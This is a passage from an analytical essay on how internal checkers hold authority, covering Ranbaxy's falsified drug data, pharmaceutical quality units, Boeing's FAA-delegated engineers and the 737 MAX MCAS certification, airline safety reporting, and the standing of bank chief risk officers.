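Rajinder Kumar joined Ranbaxy in 2004 as head of research and development. He assigned Dinesh Thakur, who managed the company's research information, to compare what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the data it held. Kumar put the results into an internal document called the Self Assessment Report. He told the company's science committee that Ranbaxy had falsified data on hundreds of products in dozens of countries to get approvals faster. *Daiichi Sankyo Company Limited Vs. Malvinder Mohan Singh and Ors* (Nath, 2018), a Delhi High Court judgment, summarises an account of the report given by the company that later bought Ranbaxy.

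According to Business Standard, Malvinder Singh, whose family controlled the company and who later became its chief executive, was at the meeting. BloombergQuint's *Ranbaxy Owners Deliberately Buried Information From Daiichi Sankyo* (2016) reports that Kumar stepped down the next day, although the company asked him to stay. Kumar reportedly complained that the company was not giving the findings enough attention.

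It is unclear how much the rest of the board knew. The Quint's *Singapore Tribunal’s Order Sheds Light on Ranbaxy’s Fraud* describes a chief executive who deliberately kept information about the American investigations from the board. But an expert at a foreign drug company told Scrip (2016), a trade publication, that at least some directors had known about the malpractice.

Thakur gave a copy of the report to the American authorities in about 2005, and they began investigating in February 2006. In 2008 the FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the United States. The same year, the Singh family sold its stake to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo. An arbitration tribunal in Singapore later ruled, two to one, that the sellers had concealed the report and must pay compensation. The Singhs argued that Daiichi Sankyo had known about the investigations when it bought the shares. Indian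 courts upheld the award. Chemistry World's *Daiichi Sankyo inches closer to recovering money from Singh brothers* puts it at 35 billion rupees (£386 million).

In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and lying to the government (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*). It agreed to pay $150 million in the criminal case and $350 million in the civil one, according to *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (HHS OIG, 2013), a notice from the US health department's inspector general. Thakur was entitled to $48.6 million.

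The civil case covered claims for payment up to September 2010, about six years after Kumar's report. Kumar had high rank and, unlike Eckard, got a hearing from people at the top of the company. But he didn't control a required step, so Ranbaxy could go on making and selling drugs without his signature.

### How a required signature loses its force

A reviewer's signature is reliable only if the data they receive is accurate. Thakur alleged that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for tests that nobody had done, according to his lawyers, Stein Mitchell. A reviewer who saw only the finished paperwork could have approved it in good faith. Reviewers can catch some fabrications by checking the original records. For example, the computer attached to a testing instrument usually records when each test ran, so a reviewer can compare those times with the printed report. But this takes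 time, and it works only if the reviewer has access to the computer and nobody has deleted the file.

Accurate test results may not stop the sale of a failing drug either. Getnick Law's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations* reports that Ranbaxy admitted selling an acne drug for 13 months after it failed a shelf-life test. Such tests continue after a batch has left the warehouse, when the quality unit can no longer hold it back and someone has to decide whether to recall it.

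Production managers can also weaken the signature if they control the signer's career. At Cidra, a production director became director of quality while the repairs he had been leading were unfinished. He knew the plant well, which is useful in the job, but he would have been judging his own recent work and that of his former colleagues. Delegated aircraft certification has a similar weakness, because the manufacturer pays the people who sign.

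A common remedy is to have the signer report to a quality department at headquarters, but Eckard already worked for one and lost her job. Junior staff had other examples too. *United States of America et al -v- Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the claim of Gilead's senior director of global quality assurance that the company dismissed him in 2009 because of what he had discovered, after telling him that his heart was no longer in the job. The signer needs protection from anyone who gains from the shipment, and at headquarters that may include the head of quality's boss.

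Deadlines can turn an investigation into a formality. They give the investigator a strong reason to blame the laboratory, because a finding of laboratory error closes the case in a day and releases the batch, while a production fault may call a month of batches into question. Eckard alleges in the complaint that Cidra often blamed laboratory errors without proof. When tests showed signs of contamination, the plant frequently blamed dirty glassware and worked on its washing procedures instead of looking for contamination in the factory. Outside consultants reviewed about 500 of the plant's laboratory investigations and disagreed with at least 30. GSK told the FDA that the review was complete, although the plant still had to reinvestigate those cases.

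The 30-day limit probably discourages the plant from leaving an awkward investigation open for years while it goes on shipping, but it probably also encourages managers to accept the first plausible cause so they can meet the deadline. A quality unit could watch for this by counting how often investigators blame the laboratory and how often the same fault comes back.

Finally, the quality unit needs enough people to read the records. Suppose the plant with ten batches a week has two reviewers, each reading for 35 hours. They have seven hours for each 200-page record, or about two minutes a page. If one leaves, the other has about one minute a page and must either skim or let batches pile up in the warehouse. Either way, the shortage is hard to see from outside because every record still gets a signature. The Cidra plant told the FDA in January 2003 that it had hired 23 quality staff, more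 than the 17 it had promised. According to Eckard's complaint, it did not mention that many experienced people had resigned.

Some companies let people outside the quality unit approve drugs for release. According to an inspection report published by FDAnews, someone outside the unit at one company approved the manufacturing records for a batch of lidocaine cream and then released the batch. The company's written procedure left out the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches.

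### How common weak quality units are

The FDA still regularly sends warning letters to manufacturers whose quality units have too little authority or do not use it. For years, one of its most frequent findings in drug plants has been that the company has not written down the quality unit's responsibilities or does not follow what it has written.

These findings show that the problem is widespread but not how many quality units are too weak to refuse a batch. An inspector can easily prove that a procedure is missing, but a quality unit's paperwork is not a reliable sign of its strength. The FDA also chooses many of the plants it inspects because it considers them risky, so its findings would exaggerate the problem if applied to the whole industry.

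Better evidence would compare how well plants perform. The FDA has been developing a voluntary programme to assess what it calls quality management maturity, roughly how far a plant goes beyond the legal minimum. It hopes that more mature plants will have fewer failures and cause fewer drug shortages. This seems likely, but because the assessment also covers things like management commitment, planning for interruptions and employee involvement in improvements, it would be hard to tell how much of any difference in performance came from the quality unit's authority. Companies that volunteer are also likely to be those that expect to do well.

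### Hostility and box-ticking

The usual objection to a required signature is that it sets production staff against the quality unit. Production staff come to see quality staff as holding up their work, and tell them as little as possible. They also learn to produce records that will pass, which doesn't guarantee that the tablets are good. The same objection applies to Microsoft's required security reviews. A quality unit can simply refuse, so it has less reason to explain itself than safety staff who have to ask for cooperation.

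The objection is partly right, but quality units can do a good deal about the problem. Some plants send quality staff onto the production floor to read the record while operators are still making the batch. In the faulty scale example, a reviewer in the weighing room might have noticed the missed calibration before anyone opened a drum. The plant would then have lost an hour instead of $400,000, and the operators would have seen that the quality unit had saved them trouble. Huising's health physicists won over laboratories in a similar way.

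To guard against capture, the quality unit can let the reviewer sort out small errors on the floor but have a colleague who was not there make the final decision on the batch.

Requiring fewer signatures also helps. If a quality unit has to approve every change to a cleaning rota as carefully as a change to a tablet's formula, its staff will soon approve both without reading them. The European rules deal with this by reserving a few duties for the Qualified Person and allowing others to carry out the rest.

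A quality unit that approves 99% of batches may be careless, or it may have few bad batches to reject because the plant's staff have learned to calibrate their scales. The approval rate is less informative than how the unit handled batches that had failed laboratory tests or been reported by operators when the warehouse was nearly full.

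## Using a regulator's authority inside the company: Boeing

At American aircraft manufacturers, some employees hold authority delegated by the FAA and act for the government, unlike a drug manufacturer's quality unit, which approves batches on the company's behalf. A manager can overrule an ordinary safety engineer as a business decision, but pressuring these employees is interference with a federal regulator. Even so, some of them at Boeing questioned the design that later caused two 737 MAX airliners to crash, and the design did not change.

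### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA delegates because it has far too few engineers to check every part of every American airliner. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. Other countries' regulators also delegate, since a manufacturer's engineers usually know its aircraft best.

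The current US scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). The FAA authorises a company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to do some of the FAA's work. The company is responsible for overseeing these employees, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2015). Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. An expert panel's review of Boeing found that the unit had more than 1,000 people, including engineers, factory inspectors and administrators (FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, February 2024).

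*Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that the company pays the unit's members but that they answer to the FAA when they do FAA work. Federal rules (eCFR) require the company to give them sufficient authority and to make sure that neither their other duties nor other people interfere with this work.

### One finding, from design change to approval

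Suppose a manufacturer designs a lighter bracket for a 40 kg oven in an airliner's galley. US rules require such items to stay in place during an emergency landing under a forward force of nine times their weight, so the bracket has to hold the equivalent of 360 kg.

The company first writes a plan that lists what is changing, which rules apply and how it will prove that the bracket meets them. The FAA uses the plan to decide which findings it will make itself and which it will delegate. At this point a manager can influence the outcome without pressuring anyone, by describing the bracket as a small revision of the old one, which makes the FAA less likely to look at it closely.

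Next, the company's ordinary engineers test the bracket and write a report to "show" that it complies with the rule. A delegated engineer, standing in for the FAA, watches the test and "finds" compliance if she agrees. The bracket holds 360 kg, but one bolt has begun to bend. She wonders whether the tested bracket was stronger than the ones the factory will produce, and asks for two more tests, which will take three weeks.

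A programme manager who wants a finding by a certain date can't lawfully order the employee who makes findings for the regulator to sign it. But he can ask why she wants more proof than her colleagues usually do, or take the question to one of them instead. If he also decides her pay, he can put pressure on her without saying anything.

If she signs, the FAA receives the company's data and decides whether to approve the change. It will see that the bracket held 360 kg but may never hear about the bolt unless she mentions it.

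Like Europe's Qualified Person, the delegated engineer is an employee whose signature has legal force. The manager can't use the bracket until she signs. But her power depends on pointing to a rule that the bracket might not meet. If a design seems to meet every rule but still worries her, she has about as much power as any other engineer with a concern.

### How Boeing described MCAS

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

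On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how this design won approval. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

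Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in June 2013, its employees discussed what to call MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system, and a delegated engineer agreed to the plan.

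Giving MCAS a familiar label was probably the most important decision in the process, because it gave the FAA less reason to look closely. According to the House Transportation Committee, neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, but the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

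Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the project's certification work to Boeing. Boeing's share rose from 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

### What the delegated engineers knew

The committee found several occasions on which delegated engineers had information that the FAA needed:

| When | What the engineers knew or did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 test | Four knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. He called the result "catastrophic". | The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. |
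| 2013 | One agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. | The committee has no evidence that this engineer told the FAA. |
| 2015 | One asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS go wrong. | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on a single sensor. |
| 2016 | One raised concerns about false sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. | Colleagues did not properly address the concerns, and the engineer did not pass them to the FAA. |
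| 2017–18 | One knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work. | The engineer did not tell the FAA. |

The questions from 2015 and 2016 described what later happened in both crashes, but Boeing could continue the programme without answering them, as the DC-10 programme had continued despite Applegate's memo. A refusal to find that MCAS complied would have been much harder to ignore.

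The questions also came after Boeing had settled on its assumptions. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. Pilots who respond that quickly can correct for a false reading from one sensor, but if they need more than ten seconds, they may lose the aircraft. An engineer who objected to the single sensor in 2015 therefore also had to challenge the assumption about pilots, and the simulator result was the best evidence against it.

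Boeing's delegated engineers could make particular findings on the FAA's behalf, but they didn't have to tell the agency about their concerns with the rest of the aircraft. The committee acknowledges that not all of these cases broke FAA rules or guidance, and that the engineers weren't required to pass on some of the information.

### Pressure on the delegated engineers

The managers of the MAX programme had strong reasons to avoid delay. Airbus was selling a competing aircraft, and senior programme officials kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

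That November, Boeing surveyed its delegated employees about "undue pressure". Of those who responded, 39% perceived it, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

These percentages are alarming but hard to interpret. The committee's report describes the 39% in one place as employees who "perceived" undue pressure and in another as employees who had "experienced" it. Someone who saw a manager pressure a colleague might fit the first description but not the second. The survey also can't show how often the pressure worked, because an engineer who felt pressured may still have refused to sign, and one who no longer noticed the pressure might have answered no.

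Boeing gave a different account of the MAX. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and Boeing had expected pilots to be able to handle an MCAS fault. Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which put more of the blame on individuals. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

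The committee is not quite consistent about whether the MAX was compliant. Its report calls the MAX a compliant aircraft and blames the regulatory system, but a fact sheet from the same month (House Transportation Committee, 2020) states that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. The engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 may have had a rule to cite if the fact sheet is right. If the report is right, the delegated engineers could have fully done their formal duty and still approved the aircraft.

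### The 2020 law and Boeing's reorganisation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, which would have covered MCAS whatever Boeing called it. Under the act, a manufacturer's supervisors commit an offence if they interfere with delegated engineers, and the FAA must approve each new engineer given that role.

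Another provision, in 49 U.S.C. § 44736, requires the FAA to assign its own specialists to advise the delegated engineers and to keep in touch with them. This may prove to be the most useful change, because an engineer who talks to the same FAA specialist every month can mention a bent bolt without formally accusing her employer. The mental health professionals in DiBenigno's Army study had a similar advantage because they stayed in close contact with colleagues who shared their aims.

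Contact with the regulator can also go too far. The FAA's expert panel heard that FAA staff had asked delegated employees for information outside their delegated work, for example about suppliers. If managers come to see these employees as informers, the employees will hear less about problems.

Boeing also changed its own organisation. In 2019 it put all its engineers under the chief engineer rather than under the managers of individual aircraft programmes, and opened a confidential reporting system called Speak Up. In 2021 it separated the administration of the delegated unit from the design engineers and the business units, and created the post of chief aerospace safety officer. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson for delegated employees.

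More recently, the FAA has introduced yearly ethics training for members of these units under a 2024 law, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026). NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) reports that the agency also intends to rely more on company units and less on individuals it appoints directly, because companies are easier to manage. Companies will therefore have a larger role in overseeing the people who check them, so protecting those people matters more.

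### Safety management systems

The 2020 law also directed the FAA to require aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS). An SMS is a company-wide routine for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, reducing them and checking that the reductions work. In 2015 the FAA issued rules requiring airlines to have one, and it extended those rules to manufacturers in 2024.

The rules require each company to name an accountable executive, who controls its money and staff and has final responsibility for safety. This role is similar to that of the owner in a risk acceptance. If the safety department reports that a repair needs 50 more inspectors, the accountable executive can't say that someone else decides on hiring.

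In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected the benefits of a formal safety management system (SMS) to its own safety and compliance "to be small", because it already had mature safety processes. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft in 2020.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The same law created the expert panel, which included specialists from the FAA and NASA. Over a year, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, examined seven staff surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews.

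The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against delegated employees. Managers could still do so through pay and through the ranking that decides whom the company puts on unpaid leave. For example, a manager who has to put three of 30 engineers on unpaid leave can include a stubborn one by moving her from 20th place to 28th, and it would be very hard to prove why he did it.

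For some delegated engineers, the new reporting line existed only "on paper". They had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. Supervisors with power over an engineer's pay and career took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Some employees said their managers' behaviour or their own assignments changed after they raised concerns.

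Employees distrusted the promise of anonymity in Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, and preferred to take safety problems to their managers. The panel reviewing Boeing could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those problems systematically. Managers could also have to investigate reports from their own departments, about people whose pay and promotion they decided.

Many employees could not explain the purpose or procedures of the SMS. The documents were complex and kept changing, and the only explanation for one revision of the main manual was "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned. Employees in every role doubted that the system would last.

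This evidence is broad, but the panel does not say how many employees feared retaliation or had suffered it. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also found that the training had become more practical each year and that a programme of SMS "champions", who taught their own work groups, seemed to be working.

FAA staff also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA's own oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting either group. The House Transportation Committee had reported similar cases in 2020, including a dispute over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from that year, 56% of the FAA's certification staff believed that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. An engineer at Boeing has little reason to risk her career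 over a finding if she expects the FAA to reverse it.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline doesn't need.

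The NTSB found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Nobody made the required record of its removal, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. In June 2025 the NTSB said the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA's surveillance.

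Delegated authority could do little about this. An inspector can refuse to approve badly finished work only if he knows the work took place. Drug companies' quality units have the same weakness when the production record leaves something out.

More than five years earlier, in June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory, had written to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering safety, and recommended a temporary halt to production. Pierson recalled saying when they met that the military would stop in such conditions, and that the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The programme head wrote afterwards that he was already taking action, but Boeing went on increasing production. Pierson knew nothing about MCAS, and his warnings did not concern the fault behind the two crashes, but they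 were much more relevant to the door plug failure.

### The FAA gives authority back to Boeing

An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. FAA inspectors were therefore certifying every new MAX themselves when the aircraft with the missing bolts left the factory. Their certification was independent of Boeing, but it didn't detect the fault, which was behind a closed panel.

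View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to return the authority to Boeing in 2023, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt. For the 787, they relied on only three inspections. The door plug blowout ended the attempt.

The second attempt was more careful. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026), Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft from 29 September 2025. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that production-quality findings over eight months were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. On 20 July, Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates for the two models involved, though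 the FAA still inspects and audits its factories.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both sides checked aircraft from the same production lines in the same period. If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient, they should have reported fewer faults. But the inspectors knew about the comparison and may be less strict once it is over. The comparison was also too short to reveal rare faults. If each side certified 200 aircraft and one aircraft in 1,000 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts, each side would have had only an 18% chance of receiving even one such aircraft (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

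The test also concerned finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure was in the design. It provides no evidence on whether a delegated engineer can now delay a new design without damaging her career.

### What airlines do differently

Safety staff at large US airlines have an advantage that Boeing's lacked. Federal rules require these airlines to have a director of safety, alongside the directors who run flights and maintenance, so an airline can't abolish the safety director's job to save money. The requirement doesn't guarantee the director influence, however, and the director has no general power to ground an aircraft.

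The director also gets information that line managers don't have. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report their own mistakes to a committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts a report, neither the airline nor the FAA punishes the employee, although deliberate or criminal acts are not protected. Many airlines also check recorder data from ordinary flights for approaches that were too fast or too steep. Both programmes are voluntary in the United States, but an airline's safety management system must include some form of confidential reporting.

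Suppose an airline's data shows that 6% of landings at one airport are too fast, compared with 2% elsewhere. Pilots report that this happens because controllers there keep aircraft high until late in the approach. The director of safety can then ask the controllers to change the procedure, and check the next month's data to see whether the change helped. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one accident per five million flights would wait ten years on average to learn the same thing from a crash. In Hickson's terms, the director can reduce an uncertainty that worries the people who run the flights.

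US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee. This excellent record is weak evidence for these programmes in particular, because in the preceding decades airlines also got better engines, better training and equipment that warns pilots about high ground.

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could safely descend and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported the mistake to their company, which warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. About six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The accident led to a national system, run by NASA, in which pilots can report such mistakes confidentially.

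Boeing's machinists in Washington state had a protected reporting agreement with the company and the FAA, and the FAA's expert panel recommended extending such agreements to all Boeing sites. These agreements could help on the production line, where a mechanic might report that his team often opens panels without recording it.

They would probably have done less about MCAS. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, so a report about it doesn't identify its author. But only a few people at Boeing knew enough in 2015 to ask about the single sensor, so their managers could easily have guessed who had reported it.

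## Rank, reporting line and pay: bank risk officers

Boeing gave its delegated engineers new supervisors, but some of the engineers kept reporting to the old ones. Banks have gone further by bringing the head of the whole checking function into top management. In 1994 only 40% of a large sample of US banking companies had a chief risk officer (CRO), and by 2008 all of them did. After a bank fails, critics often call for the CRO to have a higher rank, a direct line to the board or better pay. Listed banks publish a good deal about all three, so researchers can check whether banks that give their CROs more standing behave differently.

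### Six measures of standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, started with the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. They kept the 72 that had shares on the stock market and together held 78% of the banking system's assets. From the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things about each company in each year:

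| Measure | What it records | Across all companies and years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | Whether one officer oversees risk for the whole company | 80.6% had one |
| Executive rank | Whether the CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| Top-five pay | Whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Centrality | The CRO's pay divided by the chief executive's | 31.3% on average |
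| Committee experience | Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| Committee activity | Whether that committee met more often than the average one that year | 43.9% |

They combined these into a single index using a statistical method that gives most weight to the measures that tend to rise and fall together. They therefore didn't have to decide how much a seat among the executives should count compared with a pay rise.

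None of the six measures records whether a CRO ever won an argument. Hall, Mikes and Millo studied two UK banks whose risk groups had similar formal standing but very different influence, and the two banks might well have had similar scores.

A CRO's centrality can rise even though nobody at the bank has any new reason to listen to her. Suppose a bank pays its chief executive $8 million in total, and pays its CRO $1.6 million in salary and cash bonus plus $1 million in shares. The measure counts the chief executive's shares but not the CRO's, so her centrality is 1.6 ÷ 8, or 20%. Raising her salary by $400,000 would bring it to 25%, but so would cutting the chief executive's pay to $6.4 million.

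Companies had to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives. If the CRO was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli took the ratio for the fifth-highest-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point. If a company had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. Most of the centrality figures are therefore estimates, and many are probably too high. They argue that these errors make it harder to find an effect, and their results became stronger when they set centrality to zero for companies without a CRO.

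### Losses on the worst days

The study's main outcome is tail risk, which is the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (12 or 13 days). The average fall was 4.7%.

Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a fairly typical gap between two companies) had 5.4% less tail risk the following year, so their shares would have fallen by about 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. When the researchers compared each company with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, or a fall of about 4.1%. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

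The evidence on what the banks bought is weaker. Banks with higher index scores seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from home loan repayments. But the very largest banks held a disproportionate share of these bonds, and once the researchers allowed for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant link between the index and the amount of derivatives trading during the crisis.

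Ellul and Yerramilli also separated the CRO's centrality from the quality of the board's risk committee. Companies with more central CROs had higher profits in the crisis, but fewer bad loans and smaller losses on the worst days were linked mainly to an experienced and active committee. When they compared each company with itself over time, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk. On this evidence, a board that only raises its CRO's pay can't expect much from it.

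### A direct line to the board

A chief risk officer (CRO) who reports to the chief executive has to persuade the person who may have chosen the risky strategy. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the performance of up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than the others, which mostly means they lost less.

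The usual signs of good corporate governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance in the crisis or went with worse performance, according to a summary by Schmid and colleagues. That complicates the case for having the CRO report to the board, because a board that wants faster growth may be no more receptive to the CRO than the chief executive is.

The study also measures how shareholders did in a single crisis. A bank's shareholders could have done badly because of a risk its CRO had accepted for good reasons, and two years is too short a period for luck to average out.

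### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank may avoid risky loans and also appoint a powerful chief risk officer (CRO), who would then get credit for preventing losses that the bank would have avoided anyway. Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger CRO to manage it, which would make strong CROs look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to tell these explanations apart using the financial crisis that began in Russia in 1998. If banks adjusted their risk departments to their needs, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened them most afterwards. Instead, those banks had weaker risk functions than others over the next decade, and their scores rose no faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its lending and its choice of CRO.

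Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for a fixed attitude to risk, because something that stays the same can't explain why the bank's risk changes. But it doesn't account for a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive arrives, who might sell the riskiest loans and promote the CRO in the same month.

The researchers therefore looked for something outside each bank that could have strengthened its risk function. They used the rise in the scores of other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own score from 2001 onwards. Higher predicted scores were also associated with lower tail risk. This is evidence that the risk function itself reduces risk, provided that what a bank's peers did affected its risk only through its own risk function. That assumption could fail. If regulators had pressed all banks of a certain size both to appoint CROs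 and to lend more carefully, the estimated effect of the risk function would include the effect of the careful lending. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law of 2010, made a better test possible because it required larger banks to have a board risk committee and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks had neither when the law passed, so their decision to add them is weak evidence of how cautious they were. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares banks that had to make these changes with banks that did not, and finds no reduction in risk from either requirement. One possible reason the paper discusses is that banks treated the rules as a nuisance and complied only formally.

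These results are compatible because the CROs in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample mostly had the standing their banks chose to give them, while the Dodd-Frank banks had to create a post they might not have wanted. In a research review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) argues that risk management can limit extreme losses if it goes with a suitable business model and culture. If he is right, a law that makes banks appoint a CRO can do little to give that officer influence.

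### Banks that acted in 2006 and banks that waited

Bank supervisors from five countries made a closer comparison during the crisis. In November 2007 they met senior managers of 11 large banks and securities firms, some of which had lost far more than others. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports their findings without naming the firms.

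Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools mortgage-backed bonds and divides the income into layers, so that the top layer loses money only after the layers below it have lost everything. Several firms kept large amounts of these top layers because rating agencies considered them extremely safe.

At some firms, managers raised concerns about mortgages with senior executives as early as the summer of 2006, which gave the firms up to a year to sell or insure their holdings while it was still fairly cheap. Others did not discuss the problem at that level until 2007, when it was getting too late to do either. Some firms that avoided large losses had asked their consumer-lending staff about borrowers who were falling behind, and used the answers to decide how many mortgage bonds to hold for new CDOs. At firms that did worse, staff in one department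 might know that lending standards were slipping while another department kept buying the loans.

The supervisors thought that a risk function needed both independence and authority. None of the 11 firms seemed to have a problem with independence, but risk staff had more contact with business managers at the firms that did better. At firms that avoided large losses, they dealt directly with senior business managers, who did not see them as "remote from the businesses". Some of the firms with larger unexpected losses had also let their businesses exceed limits freely.

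Members of the Senior Supervisors Group already knew which firms had lost money when they judged each firm's management, so they may have seen good communication wherever they saw good results. They finished the report before the worst of the crisis and warned in their covering letter that it rested mainly on discussions with the firms. Their follow-up report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), put more weight on standing and criticised arrangements that gave risk-takers more status and influence than the people who were supposed to check them.

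To change a decision, a risk officer needs to know what the bank is doing and have access to the people who decide. If she lacks the authority to stop it herself, she also needs backing from someone who has that authority. She needs backing even if she has the authority, because a manager whose deal she refuses can appeal to the chief executive. At three banks that got into serious trouble, risk officers lacked different combinations of these.

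### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, and its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. James Vanasek, its chief credit officer, became its first chief risk officer in 2004.

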